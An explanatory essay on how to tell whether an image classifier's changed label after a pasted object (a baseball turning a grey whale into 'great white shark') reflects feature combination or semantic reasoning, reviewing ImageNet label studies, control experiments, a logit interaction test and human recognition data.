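If a pasted baseball changes a network's label from "grey whale" to "great white shark", the change alone is not enough evidence that the network combined the whale's skin with the ball's stitching, or that it reasoned about what the picture shows. The ball may have hidden part of the whale, or the experimenter may have tried hundreds of objects and reported the best one. Even if neither happened, the ball may add evidence for sharks independently of the whale.

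### Two objects and one label

Some changed labels aren't mistakes. The builders of ImageNet searched the web for each class, then asked people whether each photograph contained an object of that class. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that these annotators judged one class name at a time and were told to ignore clutter. A photograph of a whale with a baseball in it would pass this check as both "grey whale" and "baseball".

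Tsipras and colleagues asked new annotators to label every distinct object in 10,000 test photographs and to choose the main one. They found objects from at least two classes in 2,156 photographs. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the official label. Networks were roughly 10 percentage points less accurate on photographs with several objects, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers counted the label of any object in the photograph as correct. This means that in many of the extra errors, the network had named another object in the photograph.

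In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) used the predictions of six networks to propose labels for the 50,000 test photographs. They kept the official label wherever all six networks agreed with it, and five people judged each proposed label for the remaining photographs, about half of the total. About 29% of these remaining photographs contained several objects or belonged to a class with a synonym, such as "laptop" and "notebook".

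When a photograph shows several objects, networks also learn which one the official label tends to name. More than 75% of the photographs of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues estimated that a network choosing at random among the valid labels would match the official label "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time, but two strong networks matched it 71.1% of the time. The size at which a pasted baseball produces the label "baseball" may therefore depend on labelling habits as well as on how much of the picture looks like a baseball.

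Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of test photographs need several labels, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier studies they list. They attribute their higher rate to the thoroughness of their annotators, who at first marked every object they could find. The researchers later limited the task to objects that people notice immediately, because the labels had come to depend on how hard each annotator looked. They also found that in about 10% of photographs, networks misclassified a crop of the largest object but correctly classified a crop of a smaller one.

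These studies re-annotated test photographs, but networks learn from the training set. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), Beyer and colleagues checked the training labels only against a network's predictions, and about 90% of the labels were consistent with the predictions. This check doesn't show how many training photographs contain a second object.

A network that can give only one label per picture may answer "baseball" because the picture contains a pasted baseball as well as the original object. The one-label limit doesn't explain the answer "great white shark", because the picture contains no shark. An experimenter should therefore count separately how often the label matches the original object, the pasted object, and an object that isn't in the picture. A high rate of "baseball" shows that the network detected the ball.

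An exception is a photograph that was ambiguous before anyone pasted anything into it. Tsipras and colleagues found that people who judge labels one at a time often accept several incompatible labels for a single object. Some would probably accept "great white shark" for a distant fin in rough water. Some official labels are also wrong. At the average rate Volkov and colleagues report, about six of the 50 test photographs in a class would be mislabeled. To avoid both problems, an experimenter could first show the unaltered whale photographs to people and leave out any in which some people see a shark.

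### Simpler causes and how to test for them

Five other causes could explain why a paste produces the label of something absent. Each predicts a different result in a control experiment.

| Possible cause | Control | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The object hides evidence for the source class | Random noise of the same size in the same place | The noise produces the target label about as often |
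| The object looks like the target class | People rate the patch by itself | The patches that work are the ones that people mistake for the target |
| A texture or colour is enough | Shuffled, blurred and silhouette versions of the object | A version that people can't recognise works about as well |
| The border of the paste looks unnatural | The same object blended smoothly into the scene | The blended object rarely works |
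| The experimenter picked lucky cases | Fixed patches on new photographs | Success falls to about the level of random objects |

The noise control, which *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* includes, is more informative when the experimenter compares scores as well as labels. Suppose whale leads shark by 2 points, and noise in the ball's place reduces the lead to 0.5. If the ball hides the same evidence and also adds 0.6 to the shark score, only the ball changes the label, but 1.5 points of the 2.1-point change still came from hiding the whale. Noise also adds sharp detail, so the comparison is worth repeating with a plain, sea-coloured patch.

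Human ratings matter because a network can't reliably judge whether a patch resembles the target. For example, the filter in the automated search let through photographs of African elephants when the target was "Indian elephant". Casper, Nadeau and colleagues count an attack as successful if the network's label differs from an outside judge's, such as a person's, but they mostly used classifiers to check how their patches looked. Raters should see each patch at the size it appears in the photograph, since shrinking can blur the details that distinguish it from the target.

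Raters should judge separately whether the whole patch looks like the target and whether any part of it does. Few people would mistake a baseball for a shark, but many might agree that the stitching looks like a row of teeth. That agreement would support the shared-attribute explanation, while a high rating for the whole patch would make the result uninteresting.

Texture and colour may be enough to produce a wrong label. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues found that a ResNet50 classified a photograph of a mimic octopus as a sea snake. The octopus imitates the pattern of a banded sea snake but not its shape. Cutting the baseball patch into tiles and shuffling them would keep the colours and some of the stitching but destroy the round outline. Blurring would leave a pale disc without stitches, and a grey silhouette would leave only the outline. If the shuffled ball still produces "shark" and the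 other two versions don't, the label depends on the stitching but doesn't require an intact ball. This would rule out recognition of a baseball as the cause, but the network could still be responding to an attribute such as a curved red line.

Cut edges are rare in training photographs, and Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest them as one possible reason for the errors they found in object detectors. They also copied objects to new places within the same photograph, which avoids mixing lighting and image quality from two sources, and the detectors still made errors. One detector labelled a copied cow's foot "remote" when the foot was near a television. Such errors therefore don't require differences between two photographs, though the copies still had cut edges and could cover other objects.

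Blending the ball into the scene removes the hard edge, but an experimenter also needs to know whether the result looks natural. *Learning a Discriminative Model for the Perception of Realism in Composite Images* (2015) describes a network that predicts how realistic people will find a composite photograph. Its ratings depend mainly on visual cues such as matching colours and lighting, and don't reflect whether an object belongs in the scene. An experimenter could therefore use them to match a baseball and a buoy for visual quality, even though only the buoy belongs in the sea. However, adjusting the ball's colours to suit the sea might make the stitching less red, so a weaker effect wouldn't necessarily be due to the missing edge.

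Selecting the most successful object from many can inflate its measured success rate. Suppose each of 300 objects has a 10% chance of producing the target label in any photograph, regardless of the object's appearance. If an experimenter tries them all on 50 photographs, there is a 94% chance that at least one will succeed on 11 or more, a rate of at least 22%. On new photographs, that object would succeed about 10% of the time. The experimenter should therefore choose the object, its size and its position on one set of photographs and measure success on another. Random objects from the same collection should go through the same selection.

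### A two-by-two test for combination

Even if the baseball passes all these controls, the network may only be adding the ball's evidence to the whale's, as in the earlier worked example, where shark came second in both the scene and the patch. To test whether the two objects have a joint effect, an experimenter needs four kinds of picture: a whale scene and a neutral scene, each once with noise and once with the ball. A gravel path might serve as the neutral scene if it favours neither whale nor shark.

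For each picture, the experimenter records the gap, which is the shark logit minus the whale logit. Shark scores higher than whale when the gap is positive. These numbers are invented:

| | Noise patch | Baseball | Effect of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale scene | −2 | +1 | 3 |
| Neutral scene | 0 | +3 | 3 |

The interaction is the effect of the ball in the whale scene minus its effect in the neutral scene:

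interaction = (1 − (−2)) − (3 − 0) = 0

The ball adds 3 to the gap in both scenes, so its effect doesn't depend on the whale. Since the noise covers the same pixels as the ball, subtracting the gap measured with noise also removes the effect of hiding part of the scene.

Now suppose the gap in the neutral scene with the ball is only +0.5. The ball's effect there is 0.5, so the interaction is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Something in the whale photograph makes the ball add 2.5 more points toward shark than it does in the neutral scene. In both cases, the gap in the whale scene rises from −2 to +1 and shark overtakes whale, so an experimenter who tested only whale photographs couldn't tell the two cases apart.

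The test has to use logits because equal changes in logits can produce unequal changes in probability. If whale and shark were the only two classes, gaps of −2 and +1 would give shark probabilities of 12% and 73%, a rise of 61 percentage points. Gaps of 0 and +3 would give 50% and 95%, a rise of 45 points. The difference of 16 points looks like an interaction, although the ball adds exactly 3 to the gap in both scenes. With 1,000 classes, the shark's probability also depends on all the other scores, including the score for baseball. If a model reports only probabilities, the experimenter can recover the gap by calculating

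log(shark probability / whale probability)

This works because softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, which cancels out.

A single set of four pictures isn't enough, because the ball's effect will vary between photographs. If the effect has a standard deviation of 2 points, testing 50 whale scenes and 50 neutral scenes gives the interaction a standard error of 0.4. An interaction of 2.5 would then be clear, but one of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The experimenter should also look at the individual results, since positive interactions in some photographs and negative ones in others could average to zero.

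This test would also help to interpret the bee and traffic light example. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues write the network's mistake as "Bee ∧ Traffic Light → Fly", where ∧ means "and". A network that only added the evidence from each object could make the same mistake, even though the notation suggests that this network needs both. The patches they optimised to turn bees into flies also differed from those that turned traffic lights into flies, but this could happen without an interaction. A patch has to raise the fly score relative to the score of the original class, so the best patch for each class may include features that count against that class.

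Even a large interaction shows only that the network responds to a combination of features. The unit in the earlier example, which turns on only when pale skin and red stitching occur together, can produce one without representing an animal, a ball or a mouth. An experimenter could repeat the test with the ball at the whale's head and then far from it. If the interaction appears only at the head, the network's response depends partly on arrangement, but a unit that responds to red lines next to grey skin would give the same result.

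### How well people recognise pasted objects

Comparing networks with people is useful because a mistake that people also make can't be evidence of a peculiarly artificial way of seeing. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) describes experiments in which people tried to recognise objects in altered surroundings. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, compare people with several networks on photographs from that work, including 2,259 out-of-context images from 55 classes. Participants first saw a box marking where the object would be, then saw the picture for a fifth of a second and typed a word for the object.

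The table shows the percentage of correct answers for objects of two sizes, measured in degrees of a person's field of view. A thumb at arm's length is about 2 degrees wide. CRTNet, Bomatter and colleagues' own network, processes an object and its surroundings separately before combining them. Their DenseNet received only the object and a few pixels around it.

| | Original scene | Pasted into a suitable scene | Pasted into an unsuitable scene | Minimal surroundings |
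|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, about 2 degrees | 66.8 | 48.6 | 22.3 | 38.9 |
| CRTNet, about 2 degrees | 78.4 | 81.4 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| DenseNet, about 2 degrees | 45.4 | 42.3 | 39.7 | 46.4 |
| People, 7–9 degrees | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
| CRTNet, 7–9 degrees | 92.9 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 83.0 |
| DenseNet, 7–9 degrees | 74.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 74.9 |

An unsuitable scene misled people as well as networks, at least when people saw the picture only briefly. For the smaller objects, human accuracy fell from 38.9% with minimal surroundings to 22.3% in an unsuitable scene.

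Pasting also made objects harder to recognise in suitable scenes. For the larger objects, human accuracy fell by 18 percentage points and CRTNet's by about 5. Bomatter and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including wrong relative sizes, unnatural borders and the loss of details specific to the original photograph. DenseNet also did worse on the larger pasted objects, although its input included almost nothing of the scene. Its drop of 11 points in unsuitable scenes was therefore probably caused more by the pixels along the border than by any mismatch between object and scene, which is a good reason to include the control for borders.

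To avoid these problems, Bomatter and colleagues also made 15,773 computer-generated pictures of household objects. In some, they lifted an object 25 centimetres into the air or enlarged it to two, three or four times its size. People recognised floating objects less accurately than supported ones. Enlarging an object also lowered accuracy, even though larger objects are usually easier to recognise. People evidently consider how an object relates to its surroundings, even in a fifth of a second.

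CRTNet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with people's across 12 combinations of context and object size, but a version that used only the object reached the same correlation. Presumably much of the agreement comes from differences that don't involve context, such as large objects being easier than small ones for both people and networks. A high correlation with human accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network uses context as people do.

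Bomatter and colleagues warn that a completely fair comparison between people and networks is nearly impossible, because people have decades of visual experience. Their participants also knew which object to name, whereas a classifier labels the whole photograph. The closest human data therefore don't show whether a baseball would make anyone mistake a whale for a shark. To find out, an experimenter could briefly show people the whale with either the ball or noise and ask them to choose between "whale" and "shark". If the ball led to more "shark" answers than the noise did, people would partly share the network's error.

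### What would count as reasoning about meaning

To test for semantic reasoning, we need a definition that makes predictions. We could say that a network reasons about meaning if its answer depends on what the objects are and how they are related, even when their visual features suggest a different answer. Changing an object's appearance but not what it is should then have little effect. Replacing it with a different thing that looks similar, or changing its relation to the rest of the scene, should affect the answer.

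A network that used the meaning of a baseball should treat the ball the same way whether or not its stitching is visible, and should treat a red zip on pale cloth differently. Since baseballs have nothing to do with sharks, adding one to an image should not make such a network more likely to choose the shark label. The pasted baseball did change the label to shark, which is evidence that the network did not use the ball's meaning in this case, though it could still use meaning in others.

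Noodles and woks are a harder case because noodles are a sensible clue to a wok. To test whether the network uses the idea of noodles or only their appearance, an experimenter could paste in a packet of dried noodles, which has the same connection with woks but looks very different from a cooked dish. The experimenter could also paste in a tangle of pale string, which looks like noodles but has no connection with woks. If the string produces the label "wok" and the packet doesn't, the network associates woks with a visual pattern.

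*MindSet* (2024) presents tests of whether networks are sensitive to relations between an object's parts. One test compares an object with two altered versions, one in which the relation between the parts has changed and one in which the parts have moved but kept their relation. People quickly notice a changed relation but are poor at noticing small movements that preserve it. If networks resembled people, their internal activity should change much more when the relation changes. Some networks showed this pattern in some layers, but the difference was far from decisive. Without clearer evidence that networks respond to relations within one object, there is little reason to assume that they understand the relation between two.

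The best argument for a more generous reading is that people predicted these failures from descriptions in words. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues say that it is easy to come up with an interpretation but harder to show that it is useful, so they tested theirs by using them to choose natural objects that should fool the network. The phrase "colourful balls" contains almost none of the pixel detail in an optimised patch. If it leads someone to choose a photograph of a traffic light, and the photograph has the predicted effect, the network's features must overlap with a category that people use.

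Predictions that succeed more often than guesses are good evidence for attribute-like features. In a stricter test, one person would study the network's features and write a short description for each pair of classes. Others, who hadn't seen the features, would choose ten photographs of objects from the description alone. A comparison group would use a description written for a different pair. If the right descriptions led to much higher success rates on new photographs, luck and repeated trials would no longer explain the results.

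Even then, the person making the prediction does the reasoning. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues compare their patches to the eyespots on a ringlet butterfly's wings, which startle predators. Someone who knows that the spots look like eyes could predict that a painted pair would startle a bird too. That prediction could be right whether the bird believes it is facing a larger animal or only reacts to dark circles with pale centres.
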